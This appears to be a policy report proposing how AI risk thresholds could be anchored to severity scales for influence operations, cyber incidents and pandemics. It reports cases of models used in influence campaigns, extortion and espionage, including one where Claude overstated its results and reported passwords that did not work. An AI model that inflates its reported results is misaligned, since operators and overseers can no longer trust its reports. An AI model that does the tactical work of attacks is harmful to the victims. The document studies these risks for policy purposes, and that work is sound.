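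The operators' best-documented success needed very little technology. They claimed to have sent a fake email in May 2026, supposedly from an education office in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. A person could have written that email without AI, and a chatbot could have written it in 2023. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which is the kind of amplification that Category Five describes. Some of the operation's other claims prompted official denials, and an analyst who counted a denial as "concrete action" could argue for Category Six.

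Bogus Bylines is better evidence that a model can help operators move up the scale. The Iranian team used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English and write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles across roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators' social media comments, also written with ChatGPT, attracted little attention and were rated a Two.

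The clearest comparison comes from Fish Food, a Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, from an account with 827 followers. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 725, which leaves a factor of less than four for everything else, including the wording. Two tweets are not conclusive, but they support OpenAI's view that the accounts' followings, rather than the use of AI, determined how many people saw each tweet.

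An operation can be placed in a high category without reaching a large audience. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, ran Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each, and its posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI put it in Category Four because some Argentine news sites had carried its articles. Stop News had about 255,000 views on one YouTube channel, but OpenAI put it in Category Two because it saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media.

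### Operations that don't need to spread

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to sell influence as a service. The operator ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims, and Claude decided when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The aim was to keep the personas active for a long time and build relationships. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral, and the operator seems not to have wanted it to. By Nimmo's tests, an operation on two platforms with no press coverage cannot rise above Category Three, even if the relationships it builds change many votes.

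Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new frameworks for operations of this kind, to use alongside the Breakout Scale. In response, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) proposes measures for conversations between individuals and AI, the integration of fake personas into communities, and information contained in the models themselves. It describes the Breakout Scale as suited to campaigns that depend on going viral. It also aims to assess how much AI helps operators, which the Breakout Scale does not measure. Evidence for private conversations is harder to get than a count of the newspapers that carried a false story, because only the participants and the companies that host the conversations can see them.

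*Towards an Impact-Risk Index of Disinformation* (2022), from the Brussels non-profit EU DisinfoLab, scores single hoaxes instead of whole operations. It combines signs of reach, such as engagement and spread across platforms, with signs of danger, such as a call to action. The index helps fact-checkers decide which hoaxes to deal with first, and its finer scoring could separate operations that Nimmo's six categories lump together. As an anchor for a capability threshold, it has the same weakness as the Breakout Scale, because researchers can score a hoax only after it has circulated where they can find it.

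Harassment fits even less well. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed in reports that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Judged by reach, the effort largely failed. But the user also described efforts to silence individual dissidents, including a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a man who was still alive, and claimed that some targets had reduced their activity or given up. A campaign to silence one person can succeed even if nobody else sees it. OpenAI gave these operations no category. For Vague Focus, it rated only the public-facing part because it lacked the evidence to assess the operators' social engineering.

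The scale also gives no weight to preparation, such as building a fake institution that its operators could promote much harder later. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, at the low end of Category Three, but describes its infrastructure as more significant than its audience. The institute's website listed famous academics as its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

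### How well models persuade

Persuasion experiments measure changes in people's opinions, which Nimmo left out. Researchers typically ask people for their opinion on an issue, randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot or to a comparison group, and then ask again. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling because giving money takes more commitment than changing a survey answer.

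An earlier study with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and more than 700 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate. An evaluator who tests only the public version of a model could therefore underestimate how persuasive an operator could make it with additional training.

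Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

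The difference may be largely due to how often the chatbot argues, because one that waits for a subject to come up might argue about it only a few times in two months. The chatbot in this experiment also concealed its intention to persuade, whereas the people behind an influence operation conceal who they are, and their fake personas usually state their opinions openly and often. The 21-point figure may therefore be the better guide to what a persona could achieve in a long conversation, although few strangers on social media are willing to have one.

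A rough formula connects these experiments to the Breakout Scale:

people persuaded ≈ people reached × share persuaded

If each percentage point means one person in a hundred changing sides, a chatbot that covertly nudged a million users would persuade about 10,000 of them. A network of personas that held 50,000 long conversations, with the same effect as the open conversation in the experiment, would persuade about 10,500 people. The Breakout Scale is at best a guide to how many people a campaign reaches, and it could miss both campaigns completely because neither needs to include any public content.

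### Whether to have a manipulation threshold at all

Persuasion was one of the four categories in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Its Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The revised framework covers only harms that would be severe by its definition, and persuasion fits its criteria badly. Propaganda is much older than AI, so most of the harm is not "net new", and propaganda usually works slowly enough for somebody to respond. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release.

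In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, resulting in additional harm at "severe scale", a term its framework does not define. It called the threshold exploratory. It reasoned that the threshold would apply its existing research on how generative AI manipulates people while methods for measuring manipulation were still developing.

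The operations OpenAI has recorded support its position. Most of those in the table reached almost nobody, and OpenAI observed that the two it exposed in October closely resembled complex operations from before AI. A test before release cannot predict whether a future operator will have 827 followers or 600,000.

Monitoring has serious gaps, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the influence operation that Anthropic exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z, and that had since moved from one company's model to the other's. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. OpenAI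 learned of this only because the user came back. A company also cannot monitor a model whose weights anyone can download, or recall the weights if the model turns out to be unusually manipulative.

The two companies are partly arguing about different things. Monitoring is the only way to learn how far operations spread, but researchers can test persuasive ability before release, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore already has to examine this risk for its most capable models, and it would be a modest further step to state publicly which result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

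### A threshold tied to Category Five

Category Four is too low for a threshold, because an operation as feeble as Trolling Stone can reach it. Category Six is rare, and it includes calls for violence that nobody heeds. That leaves Category Five. Of the 30 operations that OpenAI exposed in two and a half years, one reached it, an exceedance rate of 0.4 a year among the operations that the company detected. At least five reached Category Four, or two a year, so a regulator could learn more quickly by counting Fours while reserving the threshold for Fives. A threshold might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

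> A model reaches the threshold if, without its safeguards, it would give a team of five people with $50,000, no existing audience and no media contacts at least a 25% chance of running a covert operation that reaches Category Five within six months. With the tools of 2023, the same team's chance would have been below 5%.

The limits on staff, money and contacts are meant to stop a government's existing resources from counting as the model's contribution, and the fixed baseline prevents risk creep. Category Five still isn't a harm level, because nobody has established how much damage a politician does by repeating a false story. Anyone who adopted this wording would be making a political judgement that foreign or hidden operators should not be able to get that kind of attention with so few resources.

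Testing it directly would be difficult because, by the usual statistical standards, evaluators would need about 50 campaigns with the model and 50 without to distinguish a 25% chance from a 5% chance. Each campaign would last up to six months and deceive the public. Evaluators could instead test parts of the process. Consenting editors could judge a mix of pitches written with and without the model, which would give a reasonable measure of the step to Category Four. The step from Four to Five often depends on whether a prominent person happens to notice a story, so evaluators would have to rely on expert estimates for it.

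A model would meet this threshold if it could help a small team invent and run a convincing news outlet, pitch its stories in several languages and manage dozens of personas. Dark Clark would be a Category Five incident and should prompt a review, but it would not show that a model had crossed the threshold, because its operators had a front organisation and employees in several countries and used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. Bogus Bylines came closer to the uplift the threshold describes, but it reached only Category Four.

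The threshold would miss Anthropic's case, the harassment of dissidents and any chatbot that works on its own users in private. It would also miss harm that accumulates from many unconnected fakes, such as sexual deepfakes. A second condition, based on experiments instead of reach, would cover the private conversations:

> A model also reaches the threshold if, in a controlled experiment, a persona it operates moves opinion on a contested political question by at least 10 percentage points in one conversation, and the change is still at least that large a month later.

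The 1-point effect of covert persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues is far below this threshold. The 21-point effect of an open conversation would meet it if about half of the change lasted a month. Whether a model meets the threshold therefore depends heavily on which kind of conversation the evaluator tests. The open kind is more relevant because fake personas argue openly, and by that test current models may already be close to the threshold or past it. Halting their release would be disproportionate, since most actual operations found almost no audience. It would be more proportionate to limit how many personas one customer can run and to require developers to tell each other about banned operators. That requirement might have stopped the actor behind A2Z from starting again with Claude.

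## Using cyber-incident scales for cyberattack thresholds

The victims of a cyberattack can usually add up their lost sales and repair bills, unlike the targets of propaganda. Serious cyberattacks also happen every week, so analysts have far more cases to learn from than they do for influence operations. Government agencies in Britain and the United States have graded attacks for years, and a British non-profit began rating the most expensive ones in 2025.

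### Three severity scales

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has sorted incidents into six categories since 2018, with Category 1 the most severe. It uses the same categories for every kind of victim, from ministries to individuals. Only NCSC staff and law enforcement teams such as the National Crime Agency can assign a category. The table gives shortened definitions and the number of incidents in the year to August 2025.

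| Category | What the attack does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, national cyber emergency | Causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | 0 |
| 2, highly significant | Seriously affects central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population | 18 |
| 3, significant | Seriously affects a large organisation or local government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services | 186 |
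| 4, substantial | Seriously affects a medium-sized organisation, or poses a considerable risk to a large one or to local government | 225 in Categories 4 to 6 |
| 5, moderate | Hits a small organisation, or poses a considerable risk to a medium-sized one | |
| 6, localised | Hits an individual, or shows early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | |

The counts come directly or by subtraction from three totals in Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The NCSC handled 429 incidents, of which 204 were "nationally significant" (the top three categories) and 18 were highly significant. A year earlier, only 89 incidents were nationally significant. The NCSC has not classed any attack in these figures as Category 1, and it put even WannaCry, which forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments in 2017, in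 the second-highest category.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that grew out of the insurance industry, rates cyber events that seriously harm the UK economy. According to Computer Weekly, an event must cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data for an assessment. A committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, then places it on a grid with five categories. The numbering is the reverse of the NCSC's, so Category 5 is the most severe.

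One axis of the grid is the total loss, which includes business interruption, response costs and extortion but not regulatory fines. The other is the number of UK organisations that lost at least £1,000. According to IT Brew (2025), an event is a Category 5 if it costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations (about 5% of the UK's 2.7 million registered businesses).

The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which dates from a 2016 presidential directive, has six levels. SecurityWeek describes them as running from zero, for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to five. The definitions in the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, published by the US cyber agency CISA, depend on how likely a harm is. A Level 2 incident "may" affect public health, national security, the economy or a few other national interests. A Level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable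 impact, and a Level 4 incident is likely to have a significant one. A Level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, government stability or lives.

An official can therefore assign Level 4 before anyone has suffered any harm, so the schema is as much a hazard rating as an outcome scale. The NCSC's categories also mix the two, since a "considerable risk" to essential services is enough for Category 3. Only the CMC's scale is based purely on what happened. Officials who have to decide during an attack whether to send help can't avoid some guesswork, but it makes the grades harder to use later as a record of harm.

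CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a brief from a research centre at the University of Maryland, objects that the directive gave officials no standard method for choosing a level. CISA's scoring system partly supplies one. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, staff answer a fixed set of questions about the incident and add up the weighted scores for their answers to get a number between 0 and 100, which corresponds to a priority level. Two officials who give the same answers will reach the same level, although someone still had to choose the weights.

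### What the 2025 attacks on British companies cost

In April 2025 criminals broke into the networks of two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and Co-op. The CMC treated the attacks as a single event and rated it Category 2, with an estimated loss of £270 million to £440 million. In late August the most expensive cyberattack in British history stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for weeks. The CMC rated it Category 3 and estimated the loss at £1.9 billion. Wells (2025) gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

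More than 5,000 other organisations, including suppliers and dealers, suffered from the attack on JLR, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. They make up only about 0.2% of registered businesses. The event was a Category 3 because of its cost, which NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) places in the £1 billion to £5 billion band. The retail attacks also did heavy damage to a small number of businesses. Computer Weekly contrasts them with the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which hurt far more businesses but did much less damage to each. The CMC had recorded nothing above Category 3 by June 2025, when it published the retail rating.

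When the CMC tested its method on past events, it found that some of the most talked-about attacks were not the most damaging to the UK economy, Computer Weekly reported. One of these was the 2023 MOVEit attack, in which criminals exploited a flaw in a file-transfer program and exposed the personal data of around 64 million people at more than 2,000 organisations.

The CMC's estimate of JLR's losses comes to $2.5 billion at about $1.33 to the pound. That is well over the $1 billion in California's SB 53, although much of it was lost production, which a court might not count as property damage. The estimate for the retail event, $360 million to $590 million, is below that level. OpenAI's level for severe harm starts at about $200 billion (£150 billion), roughly 80 times JLR's loss and 30 times the minimum for the CMC's top category. The CMC's scale puts losses of £6 billion and £150 billion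 in the same category, so it would need at least one more category to anchor a threshold as high as OpenAI's.

The CMC's measure is also of little use when the harm is physical. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* describes an essentially financial scale. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed thousands of appointments, and one NHS trust later confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis put its own costs at about £33 million. Even with the hospitals' costs added, the event might well have fallen below the £100 million entry point. The NCSC's Category 1 and the US Level 5 both mention lives, so a regulator who cares about deaths from cyberattacks has to use one of those alongside the CMC's grid.

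### Why a vulnerability score can't replace a damage score

Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw (over the internet or only from the same building, with or without a password) and on how much access the attacker would gain. A score of 9 or more counts as Critical, and 7 to 8.9 as High. Because the score doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the flaw, CVSS rates only hazard, not actual harm.

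Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in widely used logging software, scored the maximum of 10. Defenders rushed to fix it, and a US government review board later concluded that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted. EternalBlue, an attack tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency, used a Windows flaw that scored only High. WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue to spread, and together they did about $14 billion of damage. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

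Evaluators can still use CVSS scores to record the severity of the flaws a model can find and exploit, but the scores don't measure how much damage would follow. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to exploits "of all severity levels", where "severity" almost certainly describes the vulnerabilities being exploited. A reader who took it to mean the severity of an attack would wrongly conclude that the threshold specifies a level of harm.

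### What the thresholds describe

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that the Forum's member companies broadly agree on two cyber capabilities that call for more scrutiny. A model might enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out whole attacks by itself. Nearly all the companies also treat the discovery of "zero-days", which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, as a major step.

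The table paraphrases the wording in force in January 2026. The last column is an inference from that wording, because none of the three companies names a severity category.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Closest severity category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | More incidents in NCSC Categories 3 and 4 |
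| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working zero-day exploits, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | NCSC Category 1, beyond the top of the CMC's scale |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | NCSC Category 3, or Category 2 if suppliers suffer too |
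| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | NCSC Category 2 or 1, and potentially CMC Category 5 |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Run long scams on a scale that does widespread economic damage | Many incidents in NCSC Category 6 |

Meta's thresholds are the easiest to place on a severity scale because each describes an event. An automated break-in at a large company, followed by a ransom demand, is the same sort of event as the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover. Its category is still uncertain, because Meta specifies the network but not what the company makes, how many suppliers depend on it or how long the attack shuts it down.

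OpenAI's High threshold matches no single category because a model that removes bottlenecks makes attacks more frequent without necessarily making any one of them worse. Suppose such a model raised the number of NCSC Category 3 incidents by half, from 186 to 279 a year, and each extra incident cost £10 million (an invented figure). The additional loss would be £930 million a year, nearly half the loss from the JLR attack, though no single incident would be unusual. For this threshold, the regulator should watch the exceedance rate, meaning the number of incidents a year at or above a given category. For Critical, which OpenAI applied to its Astra model in 2026, the worst single event matters more. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same issue, listing as an open question how to treat uplift spread across many novice attackers.

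Fraud shows the difficulty most clearly. If a model helped scammers take £2,000 from each of a million people, the total loss of £2 billion would slightly exceed the cost of the attack on JLR. The NCSC would presumably grade each case as Category 6, if it graded them at all, and the CMC might not treat the cases as one event that it could rate. Of the thresholds in the table, only Meta's Cyber 3 covers this harm directly.

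Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, share the common criticism of vague wording and baselines, and add that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no when risk comes in degrees. They also point to a few thresholds that include numbers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, sets a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a doubling of operators' productivity in an early version of its framework, but later dropped it. These figures would all help an evaluator, but they measure the attacker's effort, not the victim's losses, and converting one into the other requires a risk model. xAI's threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage comes closest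 to a harm level.

Jackson and colleagues think that companies also focus too much on novel capabilities, such as breaking into a fully patched network, and may overlook how AI changes ordinary attacks. British officials have since given this view some support. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). WannaCry fits that description. OpenAI's High threshold covers such automated exploitation, but its Critical threshold emphasises hardened targets, which leads evaluators towards the systems that attackers can most easily avoid without AI.

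The Frontier Model Forum also notes that company frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally include little about skilled, well-resourced ones. Yet hostile states were behind about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting UK critical infrastructure and its suppliers that the NCSC managed in the 12 months to May 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. If the harm level is a Category 1 attack on the power grid, a threshold written for novices protects against the less likely attacker. The companies could answer that a state already has experts and so gains less from a model. That is reasonable for skill, but it leaves out gains in speed and scale.

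### Two campaigns in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic exposed two campaigns in 2025 that allow a rare comparison between AI's share of an attack and the resulting harm. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. According to Jackson and colleagues, the agent scanned thousands of network entry points, stole passwords and data, wrote malware that could evade detection and drafted a ransom note for each victim. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and the demands went up to $500,000.

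Even if all 17 had paid the maximum, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million (£6.4 million). Victims also have to investigate, repair their systems and deal with lost business. IBM estimated that the average data breach worldwide in 2025 cost about $4.4 million, and at that rate the campaign would have cost £56 million. That is a little over half the minimum loss for a CMC rating, and the CMC would count only losses in the UK.

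The second campaign was espionage, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and extracting data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attacks succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes overstated its results and reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

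The next table shows how both campaigns would be graded if all the victims had been in the country whose scale is used. It also includes the two British events for comparison. All the grades are estimates except the CMC's two ratings.

| Event | AI's part | CMC | NCSC | US schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Most of the technical work | No rating | 3 or 4 | Level 2 or 3 |
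| Espionage against about 30 targets | 80–90% of tactical work | No rating | 3 | Level 3 |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op | No significant part reported | Category 2 | 2 or 3 | Level 3 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | No significant part reported | Category 3 | 2 | Level 3 |

The two campaigns with the most AI involvement don't register on the only scale that purely measures outcomes. The espionage campaign gets middling grades on the NCSC scale and the US schema because of the risk to government agencies, and the same campaign run entirely by humans would have received the same grades. Stolen secrets rarely cause losses that can be measured right away. The harm may appear years later, when a competitor copies a product or an enemy uses what it learned about a network, and by then nobody will revise the grade.

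The models involved were not necessarily harmless, because AI's share of the work affects how many operations a group can run. If people do only 10–20% of the work on an operation, and their time is what limits the number of operations, the same staff could run five to ten times as many. That is an upper limit, because the human share includes decisions that may take longer than their number suggests, and because a group can run out of worthwhile targets. Still, such an increase is close to what OpenAI's High threshold describes as removing a bottleneck. Rating the outcome of a single campaign, which Anthropic caught early, could not have revealed this effect.

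So far, 2026 has brought more warnings than damage. Several models broke into real companies' systems during tests, but the NCSC's gravest statements about attacks by criminals and states are forecasts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Martin reports that software makers are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, which officials see as a sign that AI has transformed the search for flaws. Martin also reports that experts have not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will probably increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. If that is right, AI should first increase the number of incidents in the middle categories and only later, if at all, lead to a Category 1 incident.

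### How far the grades can be trusted

The middle categories are at least large enough for analysts to notice a change. A count of around 200 typically moves up or down by about 14 by chance. The rise from 89 nationally significant incidents to 204 is far larger than that, and a further increase of a quarter would probably stand out too. Such a rise is harder to explain. The NCSC handled about 430 incidents in both years, but the share in the top three categories went from about a fifth to almost half. Attacks may have become worse, or the agency may have spent more of its time on serious ones. The agency also selects heavily among the cases it hears about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* reports that only 429 of the 1,727 tips it received in the year to August 2025 became incidents that needed its support. The totals don't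 separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

These grades are hard to compare between countries. New Zealand has its own NCSC, which also calls its second-highest category "highly significant", but an incident there can qualify by affecting key sensitive data at an organisation of national significance. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) records three highly significant incidents in the first quarter of 2026, the first since the financial year 2021/22. The espionage campaign could plausibly have been graded highly significant in New Zealand and Category 3 in Britain. Measuring incidents by financial loss isn't enough to make the grades comparable, because the economies differ in size. A loss of £5 billion is about 0.17% of Britain's annual output, and the same share of New Zealand's would be about £300 million.

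A national scale also measures only part of the damage from a global attack. Much of the damage from NotPetya fell on companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, so a British rating would have greatly understated it. AI developers sell their models worldwide, so they need a worldwide total. Several countries could produce one by setting up their own versions of the CMC, using a common method, and adding up the losses. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) urges the United States and others to copy the CMC, though for insurance and disaster aid. He wants governments to use a category to trigger emergency funds, much as an AI policy uses a harm level as a trigger.

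The CMC's ratings also come far too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. The centre aims to rate an event within 30 days, although techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* cautioned that it might take longer in 2025. The ratings for the retailers and for JLR each came about seven or eight weeks after the attack. That is fast for an economic estimate and acceptable for revising a threshold. Leiserson expects the centre to check its first estimates against better data a year later, and the developer may have replaced the model before that final figure arrives.

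The most serious weakness of this approach is that damage depends so much on the victim. The same loose group of hackers attacked Marks & Spencer and Co-op in the same month, using similar tricks. Co-op disconnected its systems before the attackers could deploy ransomware, and later estimated that the attack had reduced its half-year profit by about £80 million. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit. The companies differ in size and in how much they sell online, so their responses don't explain the whole gap. But a fast decision by a few people at Co-op seems to have mattered more than anything about the attackers' tools.

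A regulator who counts incidents with these scales should also record, with each grade, what the attackers had to overcome and how long the victim took to recover. Hackers got into Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone to a help desk. An attack that did the same £300 million of damage by finding new flaws in well-maintained systems would be put in the same category, but it would be much stronger evidence that someone had a model past OpenAI's Critical threshold.

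## Using epidemic severity scales for biological thresholds

Cyber agencies often combine damage and the risk of damage in a single grade, but public health agencies rate them separately, at least for influenza. Before an animal virus spreads between people, they rate how dangerous it could become, and once a pandemic has begun, they grade it on a different scale. AI developers have so far had to write their biological thresholds for a hazard with no recorded outcomes.

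### Why the case-fatality ratio was not enough

In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted influenza pandemics into five categories, like those for hurricanes. The category depended only on the case-fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die of it. According to *A model-based economic analysis of pre-pandemic influenza vaccination cost-effectiveness*, Category 1 covered ratios below 0.1% and Category 5 ratios of 2% or more.

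*Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) explains that the index proved of little use two years later. By May 1, 2009, the CDC had reports of 141 confirmed American cases of a new H1N1 influenza and one death, while healthy young adults were dying in Mexico. The CDC advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing their schools. Four days later it had reports of 403 cases, few of them serious, and told schools they didn't need to close. Some health departments struggled to explain the change to communities that had already closed their schools.

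Doctors tend to notice and test the sickest patients first, so the case-fatality ratio looks too high early in an outbreak. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first few weeks of American cases gave a ratio of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. The ratio can also look too low, because people may die weeks after they fall ill.

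Even an accurate ratio is only one part of the calculation:

deaths = population × share who fall ill × case-fatality ratio

Reed and colleagues estimate that 20% of the US population fell ill in the 2009 pandemic and that 0.02% of those people died. In a population of 309 million, that gives about 12,000 deaths, which matches the toll that Qualls and colleagues report. A virus that killed ten times the share of people it made ill, but made a tenth as many people ill, would cause the same number of deaths, yet the old index would have put it in a higher category.

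### Scoring spread and illness separately

Reed and colleagues at the CDC proposed scoring each pandemic from 1 to 5 for transmissibility and from 1 to 7 for clinical severity. The agency adopted their method as the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. Analysts plot the two scores on a chart, with severity on the horizontal axis and transmissibility on the vertical.

The transmissibility score draws on measures such as the share of a community that falls ill and the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An R0 below 1.1 scores 1, and one above 1.8 scores 5. The severity score uses the case-fatality ratio, the share of cases that need hospital treatment and the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. A case-fatality ratio below 0.02% scores 1, and one above 1% scores 7. Analysts take the median of whatever measures they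 have, so one unreliable measure distorts the score less than it did under the old index.

A cruder version, used in the first weeks, rates each axis only as low to moderate or moderate to high, which divides the chart into four quadrants. Quadrant A covers the range of ordinary flu seasons, B covers mild diseases that spread widely, C covers severe diseases that spread less, and D covers diseases that are both severe and highly contagious. Reed and colleagues set the midpoint for the case-fatality ratio ten times higher in this version to allow for the kind of overestimate they had seen in 2009.

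The CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* gives positions for four influenza pandemics. The table's reproduction numbers and fatality ratios for the first three come from the vaccination study, which gives one range for 1957 and 1968 together.

| Pandemic | R0 | Case-fatality ratio | Severity (1–7) | Transmissibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 2.0–2.9 | 0.74–1.8% | 7 | 5 |
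| 1957 influenza | 1.5–2.0 | 0.03–0.26% | 4 | 4 |
| 1968 influenza | 1.5–2.0 | 0.03–0.26% | 3 | 4 |
| 2009 influenza | 1.4 | 0.02% | 2 | 3 |
| COVID-19, before vaccines | 2.5 | About 2% | 7 | 5 |

The COVID-19 row was scored in hindsight. Early in the pandemic, Think Global Health could only place the disease between 3 and 5 for transmissibility and between 3 and 6 for severity. Prevent Epidemics (2020) plotted age groups separately in March 2020 because the disease looked mild for children and severe for people over 60. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) used Chinese data and arrived at 5 for transmissibility and mostly 6 or 7 for severity, close to the scores for the 1918 pandemic.

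Later data support the higher estimate. The CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), last updated in March 2021, gives a best estimate of 2.5 for R0 and assumes that 30% of infected people never have symptoms. Its fatality estimates range from 20 deaths per million infections among children to 90,000 per million among people aged 65 or over. Applied to the age structure of the US population, they imply that about 1.6% of infected people would die, or 2.3% of those with symptoms. The real figure was probably lower, because many older people took more care to avoid infection, but the top score would still apply unless the real figure was less than half as high.

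### Rating a virus before it spreads

The CDC began developing its *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* in 2010 for influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. The tool assesses the risk that a virus could start spreading steadily between people (emergence) and how much it could harm public health if it did (impact).

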